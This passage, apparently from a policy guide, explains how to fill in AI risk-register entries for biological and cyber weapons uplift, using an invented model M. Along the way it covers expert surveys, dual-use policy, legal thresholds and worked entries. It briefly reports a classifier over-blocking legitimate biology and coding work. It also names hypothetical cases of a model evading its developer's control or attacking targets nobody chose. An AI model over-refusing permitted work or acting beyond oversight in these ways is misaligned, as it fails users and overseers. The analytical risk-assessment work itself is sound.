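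This is less reassuring when an attacker has several ways through a stage. With two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting through is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. An assessor who considered only one route would underestimate the risk at that stage by nearly half. Laboratory automation could also make the physical stages easier, so Anterola and colleagues treat those barriers as temporary protection that needs monitoring.

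They do not put numbers on the stages, the attempts or the deaths. In cybersecurity, analysts can check each input against records of real attacks and correct it, but nobody has observed the equivalent quantities for a sophisticated modern biological attack. No single existing test covers the whole path, has independent validation and still leaves room for better models to score higher. Experts could estimate each stage, but nobody has published a study that does this against a stated baseline and in a form that different companies accept. Even then, nobody could check the estimates against real attacks.

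Stopping there was right, because the list of missing evidence is more informative than a death toll calculated from six guessed probabilities would have been.

### What 272 experts predicted

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the risk directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

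The study covered the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts divided the points twice, once assuming that existing practices would continue and once assuming that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

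| | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming expertise | 120 | 84 |
| Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| 95% interval | 16.9% to 26.4% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures | About 12% | About 12% |

Weapons and cyberattacks was also the most common choice when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, with 26.8% selecting it.

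Copying 21% into M's entry would be a mistake, because the figure covers every AI system and the question did not ask what attackers could have done without AI. The figure is also not the chance of a million deaths, because financial losses alone could qualify. At the rate Anterola and colleagues calculate, AI-assisted cybercrime would add $100 billion in about 18 months. The two categories also overlap, so adding their percentages would count some outcomes twice.

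Many specialists still considered these risks serious after reading one another's reasons, and they expected ordinary precautions to reduce them considerably. That is a good reason to examine M's weapons entries early, but the specialists' agreement does not show that the probabilities are right. The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so they would not widen if most of the panel made the same mistake.

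The average may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although these were for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, which is the number people are most likely to quote.

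### False precision

Some assessors would leave such numbers out of a register because a manager may take "2,000 expected deaths a year" for a measurement and never learn that somebody guessed the inputs. Multiplication also compounds errors, so if the attempts, the uplift and the deaths could each be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. A company could even choose inputs that kept the total just below a limit. The tenfold gap between Claude and the human experts suggests that these worries are realistic.

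But a developer that releases M with a particular set of safeguards has already judged the remaining risk acceptable, even if nobody wrote down how many attacks or deaths that judgement assumes. Calling the risk "low" hides those assumptions, and two managers could take the word to mean figures a hundred times apart. Murray and colleagues add that a number can be useful even when it turns out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, analysts know to review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to disprove.

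This second argument works better for cyberattacks than for biology. With the invented figures for novices and expert groups, the chance of five years without a successful biological attack is 47% at the baseline and 25% with M. Five years without one would therefore be only weak evidence about whether M had nearly doubled the rate of attacks.

In biology, numbers are mainly useful for helping people find where they disagree. Two assessors who estimate 100 and 10,000 deaths may find that they agree about M's uplift and differ only about how many people would try. To discover this, they need each other's inputs more than the totals. This is a strong reason to write down assumptions, but it doesn't follow that every register should include an estimated death toll.

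### A range, a ranking or no number

A range suits M's cyber entry because the criminal group's attacks are frequent enough to count, and a single middle figure would hide the uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, M raised the group's successful intrusions from two a month to five, or 36 more a year. If each costs its victims between $200,000 and $2 million, M adds roughly $7 million to $70 million in losses a year. The assessor should round the figures this heavily and note that most of the uncertainty comes from the cost per intrusion.

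A ranking is enough when the assessor only has to decide what to test or protect first, provided that reasonable changes to the inputs don't change the order. In the invented biological cases, expert groups rank above novices as long as they make more than one attempt every ten years. If they make two attempts a year, they rank above novices as long as each success kills more than 5,000 people. If informed people doubt either condition, the assessor should say that the order is uncertain. A ranking also doesn't show which of the risks, if any, are acceptable.

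An analyst should not give a number when a missing input could change the estimate by orders of magnitude and no evidence narrows the range. This is currently the case for a real biological entry. The analyst should then write "not estimated" in the field, because a blank or a zero could be mistaken for a finding of no risk. The developer still has to decide on safeguards, and can base that decision on the measured uplift and the possible severity.

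For M, the assessor could write, "We have not estimated expected deaths because the number of attempts and the chance of completing a whole attack are unknown. Expert groups may add more risk than novices despite a smaller U, and nobody has tested M with them." He should also name who is responsible for arranging that test and when it is due.

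## Accounting for dual use

The estimates so far count only the harm that M might add. But most people who ask M about biology are students, doctors or scientists, and its answers may help them treat or prevent disease. Suppose a vaccine developer and the malicious novice from the biological entry both ask M why the cells they are growing keep dying. Both get the same correct answer, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which user M was helping.

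Legitimate and dangerous work commonly overlap in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A malicious user can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

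An assessor can judge the easy cases from content alone. An explanation of a patient's blood test is no use to an attacker, and a request for help killing a crowd has no legitimate interpretation. For the many requests in between, the assessor also needs to know who is asking, what they intend and what they could do without M.

### What "dual use" means

The older meaning of dual use contrasts civilian and military purposes. Export controls use it for goods such as precision machine tools, which can make parts for cars or missiles. This meaning doesn't fit weapons uplift well, because a vaccine for soldiers has a military use but injures nobody, and a terrorist who releases a pathogen is usually a civilian.

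In research ethics, "dual use" contrasts beneficial purposes with harmful ones. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe the dilemma that arises when the same research can serve both. Continuing the research may help somebody kill innocent people, but stopping it may leave patients without a treatment. Policymakers began to take notice in 2001, after Australian scientists altered a mouse virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. The work might have helped control rodent plagues, but it also raised fears about what someone could do with a human virus. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in a book with the same title, conclude that scientists should sometimes avoid a project if the potential for misuse is great. An assessor of M should use this second meaning, because the register covers injuries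 regardless of who causes them.

A 2012 US policy defined "dual use research of concern" as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to create a serious threat. The policy covered 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A broader version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

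The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year and is dated 20 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, so an assessor should not cite the old category as current. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by risk rather than by a list, as research that could lead to any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. The government will not fund such research. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

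Although the policy regulates laboratories rather than AI models, it deals with dual use in three ways that also appear in harm classifications. It exempts some research, weighs benefits against harms, and applies stricter rules to some people than to others.

### Exempting ordinary science

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent from such a design. The exemption is reasonable because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban on biological modelling would stop a great deal of useful work.

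An assessor might exempt ordinary science from M's entry for a similar reason, but he could then wrongly assume that any answer M is allowed to give is safe. If he leaves out "standard laboratory advice" because students need it, the biological entry would omit much of the help M could give its novice, who needs the same advice. The developer may be right to let M answer such questions. The assessor should record that decision with M's other safeguards and still include those answers when measuring uplift. The US government also continues to watch the research it exempted, since the policy sets up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

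### Subtracting the benefits

A footnote to the policy's definition says that some research will contribute to vaccines and other countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm. A project might therefore avoid the label "dangerous" either because it is unlikely to hurt anybody or because its benefits are large, and someone who saw only the label could not tell which.

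Anyone deciding whether to release M has to consider its benefits, because a rule that counted only harm would also forbid microbiology textbooks. But it is a mistake to keep only the *net* figure, which is the expected harm minus the benefits, and discard the *gross* figure, which is the expected harm before subtracting them. The table compares two hypothetical models, each with and without a safeguard that prevents 80% of the deaths from misuse but also loses 10% of the benefit by blocking some research.

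| Per year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths added by misuse (gross) | 100 | 1 |
| Deaths prevented by research | 150 | 51 |
| Net deaths prevented | 50 | 50 |
| Net deaths prevented with the safeguard | 115 | About 46 |

The two models have the same net figure, but the safeguard more than doubles the good that A does and slightly reduces the good that B does. An assessor who kept only the net figure could not tell which model needed the safeguard, so assessors should keep both the gross and net figures. Risk managers often use "gross" for the risk before safeguards and "net" for the risk after them, so "before benefits" and "after benefits" would be clearer labels.

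For a real biological entry, the harm is currently "not estimated", so the net figure has to be "not estimated" too. Otherwise, a company that could count its customers' research projects but not future attacks might report only the benefits and make the model look safe.

Benefits are also uncertain. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. They succeeded with 14 of 15 targets. But these small proteins are not yet a standard type of drug, and a good design must still go through a long process that may fail. An assessor who argues that a good answer from M is far from an attack should accept that a good protein design is also far from a cure.

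A net figure also doesn't show who gains and who may be harmed. M's developer earns money from it, scientists save time, and some patients may eventually get better medicines. The victims of a pandemic could include millions of people who had never used M or benefited from it, and incident studies already suggest that generative AI mostly harms people other than its users. Governments accept similar trade-offs when they build roads, knowing some people will die on them, but most people who face that danger also use the roads and can vote the government out. The people M endangers have no such influence over its developer. The assessor can't resolve this by arithmetic but can name both groups beside the figures.

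### Sorting users by trust

Under the US policy, an otherwise permitted computational study becomes prohibited if an entity of concern joins it. AI companies also distinguish between users through *trusted access*, which gives vetted users more capable models or looser safeguards. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access for specialised biological software. It argues that this would make illegitimate use less likely and provide a basis for overseeing how people use the tools.

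Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals models with more permissive safeguards for biology. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company has also enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its most capable Mythos-class models. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* provides free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for defensive work such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of countermeasures.

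These programmes are a good reason to split an estimate by type of user, since a vaccine team and an anonymous account do not pose the same risk. But an assessor who enters zero for verified users is assuming that nobody with credentials would attack. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A few skilled attackers may also add more risk than many beginners, as in the earlier invented comparison of novices with expert groups. Verified users therefore need their own estimate, which should also allow for stolen and shared accounts.

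### Defending computers and defending people

Trusted access can bring quick benefits in cybersecurity. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the repair is protected from it, so one discovery can protect millions of machines. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives selected defenders a powerful model so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas.

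Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that governments and companies hurried in October to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The UK government and other organisations took sites offline as a precaution, and at the time there were no reports of successful attacks using the flaw. The case is encouraging, but defenders don't always benefit so quickly. Attackers that autumn mostly used familiar weaknesses, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs.

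Companies can also restrict a model by task instead of by user. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public model may find software flaws but not develop ways to exploit them. This favours defenders, who mainly need to know where a flaw is, although they sometimes need a working attack to prove it matters.

Biological defences usually take longer. In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK government aims to be able to scale up the discovery and development of vaccines and treatments within 100 days. If an outbreak doubled every five days with nothing to slow it, infections would grow about a millionfold in that time. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are also incomplete. The UK still relies on guidance for these checks, and in July the government planned to decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. Detection is improving faster. A project at 18 hospital sites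 identified the cause of severe respiratory illness in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of RAND research, concludes that biology currently favours attackers. It finds that defenders have one advantage, better access to tools and knowledge, which AI may erode. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is an attempt to use that advantage more fully. The government announced the lab in October 2026 as an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models, and will provide trusted access to them. According to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

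For M's cyber entry, the assessor can count repairs defenders have already made with M's help. For the biological entry, he should list future benefits with their expected dates but not subtract them from today's risk, because a vaccine that the new lab might help develop in 2029 cannot protect anyone from an attack in 2027.

### Layers that burden scientists and layers that don't

Restricting a model is only one way to prevent an attack, and the alternatives affect legitimate users differently. RAND's August 2026 strategy divides the four layers of defence described earlier into nine measures. Three limit access to information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open-source models, and one expands checks on materials and the people who buy them. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three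 aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response.

Access limits may stop a lone individual with few resources. A state or a well-funded group can often get around them, so RAND's researchers put more weight on making an attack costly or likely to be traced. Scientists bear much of the burden of access limits, whereas early warning and outbreak response hardly restrict anyone and also help against natural disease. This is a strong argument for funding both even if the risk from AI turns out to be small. Several of the nine measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

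The layers may also fail together. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra lists three kinds of biological risk from AI: uplift, help with getting around security controls, and the design of weapons not found in nature. If three layers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, one attempt in eight gets through. More will get through if the same model helps an attacker past two of the layers, so an assessor should check for this before assuming the layers fail independently.

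### What restriction costs

Tight restrictions are hardest to justify when they block legitimate users by mistake. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. The company accepted many false alarms because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that building better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier that decides which requests to block, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. If those tests resemble ordinary use, Anthropic later considered most of the blocked questions safe to answer. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still not usable for professional biology.

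An average can understate this burden for some users. At the June launch, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards, but a virologist would have met them almost constantly. Programmers were affected too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, the company reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it had decided to allow searches for software flaws.

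When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks legitimate requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10 million biology requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Blocking so many might still be worthwhile if a single answer could contribute to a pandemic and the legitimate users only had to turn to a slightly weaker model.

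To measure how much medical research is lost, researchers would have to compare what scientists achieve with the restricted model and with the best one they can still use, the same comparison that uplift requires. Counting refusals isn't enough. Anthropic's protein experiment gives a rough indication. When the models worked on all the targets at once, 26.7% of the designs by Mythos Preview attached to their target, compared with 22.6% for Opus 4.8. A gap that size could be due to chance, and Opus 4.8 succeeded on one difficult target where Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic still lets biologists use its Opus-class models, so withholding the stronger model may have made little difference on this task. Both models did better than the 10–15% typical of such projects, so a scientist who lost access to both would lose much more. The experiment covers one early step in drug development and two models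 that Anthropic has since replaced, so it can't establish how much research today's restrictions prevent.

Restrictions on data could be more damaging than restrictions on one company's model, because biologists depend on sharing their results. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that companies already keep much of their biological data private, and that she is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. She proposes large public projects that would produce the data medicine needs and reserve only the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. This is better than closing whole fields, provided that researchers outside well-known institutions can also qualify. M's developer could test its own restrictions by recording how often M refuses verified scientists and asking them what they did instead.

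## Writing the category and filling in the entry

The assessor now has something to put in most fields of M's two entries, but the category is still blank, and none of the published taxonomies offered a heading that would be enough by itself. The assessor can borrow wording from lawmakers and AI companies, who have had to describe this risk to decide when a law applies or when a model needs safeguards.

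### How companies and governments define the risk

The company definitions in the table come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind's cyber wording is from version 3.0, as Anterola and colleagues quote it. The latest version is 3.1 (2026).

NIST AI 600-1 is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI. The EU code is the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

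| Definition | Who is helped | Against what baseline | How large the contribution must be | What outcome counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
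| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creation of known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | None in the threshold | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Threat actors | No generative AI | "Sufficient uplift" | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
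| NIST AI 600-1, weapons | Anyone | None stated | "Eased access" | None required |
| EU code | Malicious actors | None stated | Significantly lowers barriers or increases impact | CBRN attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act modelled on it | Anyone | For information, public sources other than foundation models | "Materially contribute" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
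| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anyone | For information, public sources other than the models it covered | "Caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from some cyberattacks |

None of these definitions specifies how large U must be. Words like "significantly", "sufficient" and "materially" rule out trivial help, but reasonable people could disagree about whether M's U of 3 on one laboratory task is enough. Amazon's criteria, which Gupta and colleagues describe, are unusual in requiring an improvement of at least 10% of the scale. A developer that uses one of the vaguer phrases has to choose its own number.

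The baseline is sometimes easy to miss. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no baseline, and its threshold for novel weapons has one in a footnote. OpenAI's cyber threshold also has none, but the company tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost. An attack that was always possible can therefore qualify if it has become much cheaper, which supports counting M's cheaper and more numerous intrusions as uplift.

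M's biological trial recruited adults without laboratory training, who may not be the people these thresholds describe. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and OpenAI's novices have basic training in a relevant field. If people with these backgrounds make better use of M's advice than the trial's volunteers did, the trial understates M's uplift for both thresholds. The assessor would need to recruit volunteers with these backgrounds before writing that M falls below either threshold.

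The outcomes differ even more. An attack that killed 60 people and injured no one else would be large enough for SB 53 but not for Amazon's criteria, which start at 100 casualties. It would also fall far short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the term as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses figures close to the legal ones in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory meaning to other documents. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest rules for the worst cases, but an assessor who writes only "catastrophic" leaves the reader unsure whether the word means 51 casualties or millions.

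A policy can also lack a definition. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0, although Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities. If M's developer copied that policy, M could never cross a cyber threshold, however capable it became.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 because Astra might have reached Critical, the level above High in the company's cyber thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

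The assessor should copy a threshold's exact wording into the entry, along with the version and date, because a label such as "High" will be hard to interpret once the document behind it has changed. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

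### Causal tests inside legal definitions

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the deaths, injuries or damage in the table. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must also come from one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
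- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act then excludes some risks. Information from a model does not count if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Harm from a model combined with other software also does not count if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

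These clauses add a causal test to the definition of the harm. Suppose two attackers each kill 60 people with the same kind of weapon. M gave one attacker an explanation available on a public website and gave the other an unpublished solution. The victims' injuries are identical, but SB 53 excludes the risk from the published explanation and may include the risk from the unpublished solution. Applying the definition therefore requires working out what each attacker could have found elsewhere.

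The exclusion's baseline is sources other than foundation models, so M's developer could not use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This baseline is similar to the assessor's fixed baseline of tools without generative AI, except that it changes with what is available online. If somebody posts the missing solution online next year, the definition would no longer cover the risk from M's answer, although M has not changed and the potential victims are no safer.

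The exclusion is also limited to information. If a novice describes a failed experiment to M and gets a diagnosis, the novice has received help that no public source offers, even if every fact in the diagnosis is in a textbook. Lawyers could argue about whether the diagnosis is "substantially similar" to the textbook, but for the register, the assessor can rely on the trial, which measures whether the diagnosis helped.

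SB 1047 would have excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the models it covered. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a cheaper open-weight model might have counted as an alternative source. SB 53 closed that gap by not counting any foundation model as an alternative source. But it also dropped the reference to an ordinary person, which had been useful because a novice may not be able to find a fact even when it is public.

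The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt more directly with the malicious user. It attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions resemble the tests in negligence law.

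The later amendments replaced this definition with one modelled on California's, and Anterola and colleagues give the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion for both laws. The new definition is better for classification because the earlier wording required an assessor to decide whether a better safeguard was available before deciding whether the harm belonged in the category. That condition is reasonable for liability but has little to do with what kind of harm occurred.

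SB 53 has no general clause about intervening people, but the attacker's role still matters for cyberattacks. If the criminal group using M names each target and supervises the work, the Act's cyberattack clause may not apply, because a person is overseeing the attack. The clause may apply if the group tells M to rob any company with weak security and leaves it running. The companies could lose the same amount in both cases. SB 1047 would have covered more kinds of human-led attack, because it included models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

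M's cyber entry would not meet SB 53's threshold in any case. The Act requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The entry's invented losses are $7 million to $70 million a year, spread across 36 separate intrusions.

The assessor needs the actor, baseline and evidence before deciding whether an entry meets a legal definition. He should record that decision in a separate note and keep the entry even if it falls outside that definition, because people still need protection from attacks the definition excludes.

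### Three ways to classify weapons uplift

The simplest design is to add a class called "weapons uplift" to the list of harms. NIST AI 600-1 does something similar by listing "CBRN information or capabilities" as one of 12 risks, alongside privacy, environmental impacts, intellectual property and confabulation (confident false statements). It puts help with cyberattacks under information security. Bengio and colleagues cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks in separate sections on malicious use.

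A separate class for uplift is easy to find, and the developer can make one manager responsible for it. But uplift is a change in what an attacker can do, not a harm that someone has suffered, such as an injury or a loss of privacy. In a register that counts harms, a trial that found uplift could look like an injury even though no volunteer was hurt. A heading is also too short to state a baseline. NIST's phrase "eased access" does not specify what the access is easier than, although the accompanying discussion compares models with search engines and reports that early studies found little difference.

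A developer could instead keep a separate list of hazards and link each one to the harms it might cause. Google DeepMind's policy is close to this design. Its critical capability levels describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and the company assesses a model against them as if the model had no safeguards. It doesn't consider what other public models can do until it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the policy added lower "tracked" levels for less extreme risks, including CBRN risks.

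A hazard list suits the available evidence, which is mostly about capabilities, and lets the developer act before anyone is hurt. It also works well when one capability can cause harm in several ways. For example, OpenAI calls for safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model at its High level for cyber capability, so that one hazard could link to two entries, one on misuse and one on autonomous action.

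The main drawback of a hazard list is that it can draw attention away from the victims. A board member who reads only the harm list would find nothing about weapons and might assume there was nothing to report. A hazard list can also grow without limit, because many useful capabilities could help an attacker. A microbiology course would count as a hazard if M's advice on growing cells did.

The developer could also leave its categories alone and add fields to each entry. M's biological entry would then have an ordinary heading, such as "misuse: biological weapons", and separate fields for the attacker, the baseline and the rest. Amazon's criteria already work this way, which suggests the design is practical. The baseline stays beside the result, and an assessor can correct one without rewriting the other. But fields take time to complete, and busy staff may fill them in carelessly. Separate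 fields also make entries harder to rank, since one entry may have an estimate in dollars and another may have none.

Separate fields are the best choice for M, because the main thing existing categories lack is the baseline, which a new heading would not supply. The developer can still add a "weapons" tag so that managers find both entries in one search. A company with dozens of models might prefer a hazard list as its main record, since it could describe a shared capability once and link every model to it. A new harm class is the weakest design by itself, but it may be enough for a small company that only needs a reminder to ask its supplier about weapons.

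### The completed entries

All the figures here are invented, and most come from the earlier examples. The ranges after each U are 95% intervals.

| Field | Biological entry | Cyber entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Misuse: biological weapons | Misuse: cyberattack |
| Hazard | M can diagnose problems in laboratory work | M can break into company networks when a harness gives it tools |
| Causal path | M may enable a user to solve problems that would otherwise stop him. He must still obtain materials, do the physical work and attack. | The group chooses a target and starts M, which may carry out much of the intrusion. The group then demands money. |
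| Actor | One malicious user without laboratory training. Nobody has tested M with trained groups. | A criminal group that already breaks into networks |
| Baseline | Fixed: tools available in 2021. Current: a named open-weight model without safeguards, tested on a stated date. | Fixed: the group's skills and software before language models. Current: a named open-weight model in the same harness, not yet tested. |
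| Evidence | On one harmless task, 30 of 100 novices succeeded with M, 8 of 100 with the 2021 tools and 27 of 100 with the open-weight model. U is 3.75 (1.8 to 7.8) over the fixed baseline and 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) over the current one. | Successful intrusions rise from 2 to 5 a month. U is 2.5 over the fixed baseline. |
| Estimate | Not estimated, because the number of attempts and the chance of completing a whole attack are unknown | $7 million to $70 million in added losses a year, compared with the fixed baseline |
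| Legitimate uses | Teaching, medicine and vaccine research. The same advice helps all of them. Benefits not subtracted. | Finding and repairing software flaws. List of completed repairs attached. Benefits not subtracted. |
| Victims | Strangers to the user and to M, possibly in very large numbers | The companies attacked and people who depend on them, such as hospital patients |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if M gains new tools, a better open-weight model appears, staff find a credible attempt at misuse, or a trial with trained groups ends | 1 March 2027, or sooner if M gains new tools, a victim or the police report its use, or M attacks a target that nobody chose |
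| Owner | Head of biological safeguards | Head of cyber safeguards |

The estimate in the biological entry is too imprecise to show whether M adds anything to what the open-weight model can do. With 100 people in each group, a U of 1.1 is compatible with M being somewhat worse than that model or with M raising the success rate by about 70%. The developer would need a larger trial before using this comparison to justify weaker safeguards.

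An entry that relies on such a comparison should also need more senior approval. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If a comparison with other developers' models is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. M's developer could adopt both rules without changing the entry's fields.

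The estimate in the cyber entry uses only the fixed baseline, so it doesn't measure how much harm withholding M would prevent. Testing the open-weight model is therefore the most useful next step.

Both entries need a review date as well as a list of events. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. OpenAI's requirement is a good rule for M's review field because it makes the assessor decide in advance what would change his mind.

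Reviewing an entry only on set dates can be too slow. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to confirming it within a few weeks, and a quarterly review could have missed the change. Waiting for certain events to prompt a review can also fail if nobody is watching for them. For example, the owner of M's biological entry has to follow new open-weight releases because their developers will not notify him.

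### Common faults in weapons entries

A register can count one risk twice if it lists the same finding under two headings. Such entries usually cite the same trial and describe the same attacker and victims. This could easily happen to a company that copied both of OpenAI's frameworks. The High level for biology and chemistry in one has almost the same wording as Tier 2 for CBRN in the other, so a single result would give M both labels. The assessor should keep one entry and put both labels in it. To check for duplicates, the assessor can cover one entry and see whether the register is now missing any possible attack.

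Some entries treat a capability as if it were a harm. One might read "M outperforms expert virologists; severity: catastrophic", which gives a test result but doesn't say who could be injured or how. Another sign of this mistake is an estimate that rises whenever M's score does, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about attackers or their chances of success. The score belongs in the evidence field, and the estimate should stay at "not estimated" until someone can connect the score to it.

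An entry without a baseline often contains words such as "limited", "minor" or "significant" with nothing to compare them to. The assessor can test a sentence by adding "compared with" and trying to finish it from the entry alone. Entries that use a recognised scale need this check too. In OpenAI's governance framework, Tier 1 for CBRN covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, while Tier 2 compares models with the tools of 2021. A reader who sees only a tier number could easily assume that both tiers use the same baseline.

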